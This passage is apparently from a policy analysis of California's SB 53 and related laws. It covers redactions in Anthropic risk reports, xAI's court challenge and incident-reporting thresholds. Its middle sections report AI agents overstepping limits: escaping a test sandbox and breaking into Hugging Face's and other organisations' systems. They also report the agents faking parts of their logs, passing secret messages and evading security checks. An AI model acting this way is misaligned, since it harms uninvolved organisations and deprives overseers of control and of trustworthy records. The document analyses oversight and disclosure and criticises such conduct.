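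> Graduates with the model wrote workable plans in 9 of 20 cases, against 4 of 20 without it. The model helped most with [redacted for public safety: one stage of production].

Readers know that something is missing, what sort of thing it is and why the developer removed it. If the developer summarised the trial instead, it might write:

> We tested whether the model helps people with scientific training to plan chemical attacks. It gave some help, but the results did not change our assessment of the risk.

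Every word of that could be true. Readers would have no idea that the success rate more than doubled, or that the groups were so small that chance might explain part of the difference. Since SB 53 asks only for summaries, the passage would probably comply. Suppose, finally, that the developer never ran the trial:

> The model answered 71% of the questions on our test of chemical knowledge correctly.

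A reader can't tell from this passage that the developer didn't test whether people do better with the model than without it. The omission would be noticeable only if the developer's framework had promised such a test, and large developers' frameworks seldom commit them to a particular one. Someone comparing the three companies' passages might well find the last one the most reassuring, although that company knows the least about its model.

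Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how a summary can leave out important information. To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what that sentence left out. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so "none" could include an employee who thought the chance was 40%. Five employees had first given a higher answer, as Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question.

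METR called the sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that part of the report. A reader checking only for redactions would not have noticed the problem.

### Marked redactions since January 2026

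Four risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026 contain marked redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts those in the report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which covers the company's models as a whole, contains two more. Several outsiders have commented on the August edition, including rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The source for the report on Claude Mythos Preview is weaker because it is a software vendor's blog post, WaveSpeed's *Claude Mythos Preview system card findings*.

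| Anthropic report | Marked redactions | Reason given | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Five passages | Intellectual property for four, public safety for one | METR read the full text |
| Risk report (February) | At least two: a whole appendix and a detail about access to model weights | Public safety | METR reviewed the section on automated research |
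| Risk report, Claude Mythos Preview | Some sections | Intellectual property and preventing misuse | Some external reviewers, according to WaveSpeed |
| Risk report (August) | Include details of gaps in monitoring, and an incident | For the monitoring gaps, keeping them out of search indexes and training data | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request one and had not |

METR judged the sabotage report's redactions on their scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside.

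METR also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, though it accepted that the passage was commercially sensitive. In a document covered by SB 53, Anthropic would have had to show that the passage was a trade secret or find another ground for removing it. The redacted appendix in the February risk report would raise a similar problem. Anthropic removed its title along with its text, and the note gives "public safety considerations" as the reason but hardly describes what is missing. The only clue to the appendix's subject is its position just before an appendix on the security of model weights.

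But the clause may not apply to any of these reports. It covers documents a developer publishes to comply with the act's transparency section. Anthropic's risk reports belong to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not its SB 53 framework, though the company says a risk report "may serve some regulatory requirements". So its redaction labels may reflect its own practice more than a legal duty. The practice predates the law, since METR used the same four tests on a pilot sabotage report in 2025.

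The documented redactions all come from one company's voluntary reports, and no one seems to have published a count of redactions in frameworks and system cards across developers. If marked redactions are rare in the documents that SB 53 requires, the most likely reason is that developers don't need them, because they can leave a sensitive detail out of a summary without justifying the omission or keeping the missing text for five years. The Astra report omits OpenAI's trigger for self-improvement in this way. Redaction makes more sense when a company writes a full document for insiders or reviewers and then cuts it for the public, as Anthropic did with the sabotage report.

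METR's review suggests that unmarked omissions matter more than redactions. The redacted passages had no large influence on its conclusions, but METR withdrew or softened some of its criticisms after Anthropic answered questions privately, and those answers aren't in the published report. Other answers gave METR new reasons for doubt. Anthropic had used a model to check whether its training tasks rewarded seeking power, and the February risk report says the check failed to run on "a small minority" of them. METR learned that it was 4%, which added some uncertainty, although a basic human review of those tasks mostly resolved its concerns. Anthropic also told METR of problems in its test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a side task, and said the model probably performed worse than it had reported.

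In its reviews, METR judged five redactions but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published any of the larger body of private evidence that the company left out without marking the omissions.

### Who decides what is too sensitive

The developers' argument for withholding details is strongest for security. If a company publishes exactly how an AI agent could evade its monitoring, an intruder, a malicious employee or a later model trained on the information could use it. That last risk is why Anthropic wanted some details of its monitoring gaps kept out of search indexes and training data. Rud.is, otherwise critical of the gaps, called this "a reasonable call but still a notable extra gap in transparency".

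Details of dangerous-capability tests can also help attackers. A would-be poisoner who knew the production stage blacked out in the invented chemistry report would know which questions to ask. Publishing a developer's test questions can spoil the test if they end up in the next model's training data. A detailed account of how a company trains or tests its models could also save a competitor months of work. METR had the full text and agreed with Anthropic that most of the four passages contained intellectual property.

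Security doesn't require developers to withhold much general information, though. In the February report, Anthropic listed ten controls on access to its model weights and redacted only part of one. It also admitted that most of its staff let its coding agent make changes and run simple commands without reviewing each one. If Anthropic could publish that safely, other companies would need a good reason not to disclose similar weaknesses in general terms.

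Critics object that the developer judges whether its own redactions are justified. In *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, defended a different California law by arguing that AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know". The objection fits SB 53's redaction clause well, because a company may honestly believe that a passage is dangerous to publish and also benefit from removing it if it is unflattering.

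An outside reviewer only partly solves this problem. Anthropic chose METR as a reviewer and had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the automated-research section. METR disclosed this right and said it wants to limit such rights to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, which was quite critical. For the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company, was responsible for deciding whether to get an outside review. Thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees should at minimum ask for one next time.

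### How xAI argued for secrecy in court

xAI took the trade-secret objection to court on 29 December 2025. It challenged AB 2013, a California law that took effect on the same day as SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on at least twelve topics, according to the court's account in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include who owns the data, roughly how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work.

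xAI said that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. Its argument runs roughly as follows. A trade secret is property, and it stops being a secret once the owner publishes it. A law that forces publication therefore destroys the property, and under the Fifth Amendment the government can't take property without paying for it. xAI also claimed that AB 2013 compels speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and is so vague that it violates due process, as a legal alert on Mondaq explains.

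xAI's property and vagueness claims are in tension. To show that the law would destroy its secrets, xAI has to argue that a high-level summary must contain specific, valuable details, but its vagueness claim depends on companies being unable to tell how much detail the summary requires. Lawyers often plead inconsistent claims, and xAI could answer that an unclear rule frightens companies into disclosing too much. But if a company can comply with a general description, it hasn't obviously lost a secret.

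The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects more bluntly in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted material it got from other people. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, which makes it harder to argue that no AI company could operate under the law.

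On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that at a hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The only ruling is therefore preliminary, and judges' questions aren't a reliable guide to how they will vote.

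SB 53 should be easier to defend than AB 2013 against xAI's property claim, because developers can redact trade secrets. Mondaq lists exemptions in AB 2013 for certain security, aircraft and defence systems, but none for trade secrets in general. The compelled-speech claim applies more easily to SB 53, which also makes companies publish statements they might prefer not to make. If the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in broad terms, California would have more room to require fuller reports. A ruling for xAI could encourage developers to challenge SB 53's existing reporting requirements.

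### New York's rule on redacted copies

New York came close to giving the state access to unredacted safety plans, which California doesn't ask for. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Under that version, the public would have seen a redacted safety plan and the state's attorney general could have read the full text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

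The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the five purposes, the duty to describe and justify each redaction, and the five-year rule. It no longer gives the attorney general access to the full text. Both states therefore considered giving officials an unredacted copy but ended up only requiring the developer to keep one.

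New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California dropped a similar phrase from its bill in 2025. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, is therefore slightly wrong to say that the two states require identical frameworks as well as identical transparency reports. The phrase could matter more than the redaction clause, because a developer that has to write in detail would have to mark what it then removes. But New York, like California, requires only summaries of risk assessments in release reports.

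New York also has an office within its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting or publication requirements, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could probably use that power to ask developers for their unredacted documents. In California, the Legislature would have to pass another law to create a general duty to send the state those documents.

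### What would settle whether redaction matters

The easiest step is to count the marked redactions in the frameworks and release reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have published since January 2026, noting the length of each and the reason given. If there are only a handful, critics would do better to press for fuller summaries than to contest the redactions.

A count can't show whether the missing text matters. An independent reviewer would have to read the full documents of several developers, as METR did for one Anthropic report, and say whether any conclusion would change. The reviewer should also compare a sample of summaries with the underlying test results, since Anthropic's survey sentence suggests that this comparison would reveal the larger problems. Companies that invite reviewers may not be typical of those that don't.

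Only a dispute would establish what "necessary" means. The Attorney General could demand the retained text of a redacted passage and, if the reason for the redaction seemed weak, ask a court to rule on it. If the five-year retention period runs from publication, developers may start discarding the unredacted versions of their earliest SB 53 documents in January 2031, so a challenge to those redactions may need to begin before then.

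## What the public learns when something goes wrong

Unlike safety plans and release reports, reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53 go to the state in confidence, and the public gets a yearly total at most. This arrangement had its first real test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public learned a great deal about the intrusion, but none of it from a report under the act.

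### Four kinds of incident

A frontier developer must report four kinds of event involving its frontier models. The California Legislature defined them as follows, though the short names are not in the act:

- Weight theft: someone gets into a model's weights without permission, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
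- Loss of control: the developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Every category of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report, except deception by a model, requires harm to have already happened. One injury is enough to make weight theft or loss of control reportable, while catastrophic harm has to reach the scale in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the company wouldn't have to report it as weight theft until someone was injured as a result.

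Late amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of reportable incidents "to those that actually result in harm", according to the California State Assembly's September 2025 analysis. The act's whistleblower section still uses a broader definition of an incident, which also counts theft of model weights that leads to property damage. That definition helps decide which employees the act protects, so such a theft could matter for protecting an employee even if the company doesn't have to report it.

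The act doesn't define "discovering" an incident, although discovery starts the reporting deadlines. Developers have 15 days to tell Cal OES, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority when death or serious injury is imminent. Only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to report. For models below the compute threshold, the act only encourages developers to report.

### What the state receives, and what it passes on

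Cal OES's reporting system must ask for four things:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could complete the incident report in a few sentences. The required items don't include which safeguards failed, how long the developer took to notice, or what it has changed since. These items are a minimum, though, so Cal OES could probably add questions without a new law.

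Members of the public, like developers, can report incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A company attacked by an AI agent could presumably report the attack through the portal too, if it knew that a frontier model was responsible.

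CalMatters (2025) wrote that the state will share these reports, which are exempt from public records requests, with the Legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. The act permits this sharing but does not require it, so lawmakers may not see the reports either.

The yearly reports that Cal OES must produce from 1 January 2027 will be anonymous and "aggregated", but the act doesn't say whether that means one total, a total for each kind of incident or something more detailed. The reports must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

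Cal OES does not seem to have published anything about incidents yet. Its portal page had no figures in May 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident hadn't met the threshold, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't give a number, so the public doesn't know how many reports, if any, Cal OES has received.

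### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no open internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without help, days before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source.

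The agents took about 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to a press account in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI hadn't released. The unreleased model did most of the work, and the agents downloaded source code and other information, according to Metz and Stone's Bloomberg coverage of OpenAI's later report. OpenAI told the hearing that it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

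The public learned about these events at different times:

| What happened in 2026 | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Models under test reached the open internet, and an internal OpenAI team noticed | By 26 May | 26 August, from OpenAI's report |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which described an autonomous AI attacker |
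| OpenAI connected the attack to its own models | By 21 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Agents faked parts of their own activity logs | During the period METR studied, 26 June to 13 July | Late August, from METR |

OpenAI admitted in the August report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. The delay in disclosing the May escape therefore mattered most, because if outsiders had known about the escape, they could have asked about containment before the July attack.

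### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The intrusion wasn't weight theft under the act. Nobody has reported that the agents took or altered a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt.

The incident came closer to catastrophic harm in type, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what happened. But the harm was far below the act's threshold. Nobody was hurt, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial damage as limited.

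The act counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it excludes the OpenAI incident, even though most people would say the company lost control of its agents. The remaining category is deception, which doesn't require any harm.

At the August hearing, Snow gave the state's answer that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold". He also said the public knew about such incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily, not because the law required it. The local news site Mission Local reported the state's position in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

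Snow didn't say which part of the definition the incident failed to meet. When Bauer-Kahan listed the requirements for him, she mentioned computing power, money, 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage, but not deception. The background paper for the hearing also left out deception, describing the incidents developers must report as those "resulting in death, bodily injury, or more than $1 billion in damages". Cal OES may have considered deception privately, but its public explanation doesn't show that it did.

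### The argument over deception

The intrusion counts as deception only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every means they had to solve the task.

Mission Local has since reported that METR found agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, also found that agents tried to avoid automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents seemed to put less effort into avoiding human detection, which gives OpenAI some basis to argue that they were working around obstacles rather than misleading anyone. Still, the act's test concerns techniques, and faking a log is a deceptive technique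 whatever the motive.

The deception must also happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED read this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the test was meant to measure hacking on a set task in a controlled environment. The narrower reading fits the text better. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safeguards off invites a model to defeat security controls, but it intended the agents to stay in the sandbox, so it is hard to say that it designed the test to make them deceive it.

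The hardest question is whether the intrusion demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". It arguably did, because models attacked an uninvolved company for days with no human directing them, while about 700 agents cooperated. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI models make them more capable of harm, and that this incident was a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage. The act also doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. If the baseline is the risk OpenAI expected before the test, the intrusion probably revealed a higher one. If it is how dangerous the models already were, the intrusion only revealed existing risk.

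On the evidence now public, the intrusion probably meets every part of the definition except this last one, which it may or may not meet. Snow spoke 16 days before METR's findings came out. In September a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable.

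Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to the definition. A developer must decide whether its model deceived it and whether the risk has increased before it knows whether it has to report, but reports are meant to help the state find those things out. The same problem affects the deadline. If OpenAI had to report and discovered the incident by 21 July, the deadline was 5 August at the latest. If the May escape had counted as an incident on its own, the deadline would have been 10 June, about a month before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

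A report would have told the public very little in any case. Suppose OpenAI had filed one. An invented entry with all four items might read:

> Date: 9–13 July 2026. Reasons: a model used deceptive techniques to get around our monitoring, in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Description: during a cybersecurity test, AI agents left their test environment and entered another company's systems. We have contained them. Internal use: yes.

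Cal OES would have kept that entry confidential, and in 2027 the public might have seen the intrusion only as one more incident in a total. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts were "probably more helpful than what we're gonna get" under the act. With a lower reporting threshold, officials would have learned about the intrusion, and perhaps about the May escape, but the public would have known no more than it did.

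### How the public found out instead

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first account. It could describe what had happened to its systems, but not whose models had done it or why. OpenAI disclosed both five days later, and its August report added the history going back to May. The public account depended on Hugging Face noticing the attack, OpenAI tracing it to its own models, and both companies choosing to disclose what they knew.

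OpenAI also gave outside investigators access. John Lindsay, who works on security at the company, told the August hearing that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping with the response and that outside researchers were conducting their own reviews, because "we don't wanna mark our own homework". But OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how serious its security failures were or how well it responded, which are the things anyone comparing OpenAI with another company would most want to know. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced his own investigation.

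Other incidents came out in 2026 by similar routes:

| Developer | Incident | How it became public | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI, 20 July | None reported |
| OpenAI | Agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters, September | None reported |
| Anthropic | Claude models got into three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic, 30 July | An outside group, which Anthropic didn't name at the hearing |
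| Meta | A model got into the systems of an outside business | Meta, by 10 August | Not known |
| Google | None disclosed | – | – |

Anthropic found its cases because of OpenAI's disclosure. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs. In three cases, an outside evaluation partner had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the model found that it did and got into the systems of organisations whose names resembled those in the test. Guru stressed that Claude hadn't broken out of a sandbox, and said that no customer data was affected. These cases therefore fit the act's definition of deception less well than the Hugging Face intrusion does.

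Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report that case even if it had injured someone. She suggested the state might need to consider a lower compute threshold, since less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

Much less is public about Meta's incident. Snow mentioned the company alongside OpenAI and Anthropic at the hearing, and Mission Local confirms that Meta publicised an incident, but neither account describes the model, the victim or the harm.

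Google hadn't disclosed a similar incident when KQED reported in July, and Snow didn't name Google in August. KQED had warned that the other developers' silence, which then included Meta's, didn't show that nothing had happened. Google's containment may have worked, it may not have searched its logs, or it may have found something and decided not to publish it.

The companies' own disclosures are public and name the developers, which makes them more useful for comparison than anything Cal OES will publish. But each company chose what to search for and what to describe. A reader can see that OpenAI's agents escaped containment while Claude used a connection someone had left open. The reader can't tell whether such incidents are more common with OpenAI's models than with Anthropic's, because OpenAI hasn't published a figure like Anthropic's three incidents in about 141,000 logs.

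### Europe and New York

Europe already had a version of the same duty. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar than California's law. Its definition of a serious incident, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers:

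- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

It sets no dollar threshold for property damage, and an incident counts if an AI system leads to the harm "directly or indirectly". DLA Piper adds that the law leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. Vague terms may lead to more reports, but they also give each company more room to decide what "serious" means.

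*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, found that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the European law, though future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, about the intrusion. California officials said their law didn't require a report of the same incident.

European reports should also be fuller. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", and California's four items don't include corrective measures. According to act legal, the European Commission has published a reporting template and clarified that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to file. But the reports go to officials, so the public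 can't use them to compare developers either.

New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, which should bring faster reports from 2027 but not more of them. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, a commentary for European developers, calls the state's requirement more demanding than the one they face at home. That may be true of the deadline in most cases, but not of what counts as an incident. Arnold and Llerena found that New York, California and Illinois all define a critical safety incident identically. If the Hugging Face intrusion had happened in 2027, OpenAI could have used the same argument for not reporting it in all three states.

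### The changes OpenAI proposed

In August, OpenAI requested an expansion of SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". The wording Engadget quoted describes these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

This would cover the stage of a model's life when the Hugging Face intrusion took place. But the quoted text includes a duty to monitor for serious incidents and no stated duty to report them. If California added this duty without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI could observe the same events again and still not have to report them to Cal OES.

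The definition is also narrow because it requires harm to a third party's confidential information. According to Metz and Stone, agents also got into OpenAI's own cloud network and read nearly 1,000 stored passwords and access keys. That wouldn't count as a serious incident under the proposed wording, even though it shows a model defeating the controls of the company that built it. The proposal also calls for stronger cybersecurity to keep models from getting around internal controls, but it doesn't mention reporting a model that gets around them.

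Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the rules and investigate. They argue that covering more events would add little burden, because most could wait for a periodic report and the existing laws require so little information.

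On 4 September the lawmakers behind the three state laws (Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois) called for a safety pact that AI companies would negotiate and third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the pact wouldn't replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

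### Why a yearly total can't rank companies

Suppose Cal OES's first report says developers reported four critical safety incidents. If the act covers six companies, within Brookings's estimate of five to eight, there are 126 ways to divide the four incident reports among them. One company could have filed all four, or four companies could have filed one each. A reader couldn't tell from the total which company to worry about.

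Naming the companies wouldn't be enough to compare their safety, because the incident counts are so small. If two equally safe companies each average two reportable incidents a year, and incidents happen independently, their totals will differ by chance in about 79% of years and by at least two in about 44%. A newspaper's annual ranking would usually reflect chance rather than a difference in safety.

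The totals also depend on how hard a company looks and how it reads the definition. Here is an invented example:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that met the definition | 4 | 12 |
| Incidents the company noticed | 4 | 3 |
| Incidents it judged reportable and filed | 4 | 1 |

Company B had three times as many incidents but looks four times safer. A gap like this is plausible. Before Anthropic searched its logs, it would have counted none of its three intrusions, and a company that never searched would still count none. A high count could come from a dangerous company or a candid one, and readers can't tell which without knowing how each company monitors its models.

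Anonymity makes the problem worse because there are so few companies that almost any useful detail could identify one. If Cal OES wrote that agents in one incident had attacked a site that hosts AI models, readers would know it meant OpenAI. To keep companies anonymous, the office would have to remove the details that make an incident worth reading about. Totals over several years might still show whether reported incidents were becoming more common across the industry, as long as the definition of an incident and the companies' interpretation of it stayed the same.

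### What would settle whether the threshold is too high

To help judge the threshold, this table applies it and two alternatives to well-known incidents. One alternative drops the injury requirement from loss of control, and the other uses OpenAI's proposed wording as a trigger for reporting as well as monitoring. Except for Cal OES's statement about the Hugging Face intrusion, the answers are estimates based on public accounts.

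| Incident | SB 53 now | Loss of control without injury | OpenAI's wording as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No, according to Cal OES; arguable as deception | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI model that posted to GitHub | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Hijacked German website | Probably not | Probably | Unclear |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Probably not | Arguable, since Claude used a connection left open | Unclear, since little is public about what data the models reached |

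A reporting rule that misses every incident in the table is hard to defend as a source of early warning, but so is one that brings in thousands of trivial reports for Cal OES to sort through. Ziosi lists how to triage incident reports among the decisions California still has to make. Cal OES says it is reconsidering the thresholds, so it could reasonably ask how many reports a wider rule would produce.

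Anthropic's search is the best evidence so far, and it suggests that a wider rule might produce a manageable number of reports. The search found three intrusions in about 141,000 logs, which would mean three reports at most. But those logs came from cybersecurity tests at one company, and models used for everyday coding might cause far more minor breaches of the rules.

Cal OES could ask every large developer to search its logs from the same months of testing and internal use, using the same written definition of an escape or intrusion, and to report how many cases it found and how many logs it searched. If each company found a handful, the injury requirement would be keeping out reports that the state could easily handle. If some found thousands, the state would need a threshold, but probably one based on what the model did rather than whether anyone got hurt. Cal OES could then publish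 the results and name each company, which would require the companies' consent or a change in the law.

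## What the confidential channels tell the public

Incident reports reach the state after something has gone wrong, but SB 53 also has two confidential channels that could provide an earlier warning. Large frontier developers send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, and employees who work on safety can report dangers to the Attorney General. The public can't use either channel to compare named developers, so their value depends on how they affect companies and officials.

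### The internal-use summary

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer gives the office in writing. A summary might cover the risk that an AI agent writing code for the company gets past its controls and attacks other organisations' computers.

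The sentence requires a developer to summarise the assessments it makes, but not to make any. The duty to make them comes from the developer's own framework, which must describe how the company assesses the risk from internal use and which the company must follow. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks cover internal use only in part, so each company largely decides how many assessments it has to summarise. One developer could send four detailed summaries a year and another none, and both might be complying with the law.

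The act doesn't define "internal use" either. Staff who write software with an unreleased model are clearly using it. It is less clear whether a company uses a model when it tests the model's hacking skills, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that counts tests as use would have much more to report than one that doesn't.

How often a developer files affects how much warning the state can get. The attack on Hugging Face began at least 44 days after an OpenAI team noticed the May escape. If a developer files every three months, the chance that a filing date falls within a gap of that length is roughly even. If it files once a year, assuming that counts as reasonable, the chance is about one in eight. A summary filed in that gap would help only if the company had already assessed what the escape meant.

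Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may read a summary. The act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, so Cal OES could legally leave them unread. A developer that fails to send a required summary risks a fine, which only the Attorney General can seek, but the act doesn't direct Cal OES to tell the Attorney General when a summary is missing.

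Cal OES's yearly report will cover only incidents, so the public won't even learn how many summaries developers have sent. An outsider can't tell whether Meta, for example, has sent any, how often it has chosen to send them, or whether it thinks it has anything to send. The Legislature's reason for confidentiality is public safety, which may justify withholding a summary's contents but is a weak reason to withhold a list of who filed and when.

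### Models used only inside a company

The secrecy matters most for models that a company never releases. A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to publish the model's name, abilities or test results. The framework applies to the model but describes the company's general approach. The confidential summary may be the only document SB 53 requires about that particular model.

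The Hugging Face intrusion showed that a company's most capable models may be unreleased. Developers also use their models to build the next ones. Ziosi lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely, among the problems California will have to address. That research would happen inside a company, possibly months before any release.

Release reports eventually give the public some of the missing information. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra has a section on internal deployment, but the company didn't publish it until launch day.

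Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework or submit a confidential summary. If a well-funded start-up trained a frontier model and used it only for its own research, the act wouldn't require it to publish anything about the model. The state would learn of the model only through a reportable incident or an employee's complaint.

The Legislature's findings support more openness than this. It found that companies research the effects of their own technology, and that public trust "would significantly benefit from access to information" about what frontier AI can do. That reasoning supports requiring developers to publish internal-use assessments, a duty lawmakers dropped from the bill in 2025.

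California may now revisit the question. After the summer's attacks, Newsom convened four experts to advise on changes to the state's AI laws, and he released their recommendations on 18 November 2026. One would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Another would let the state cap that work (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

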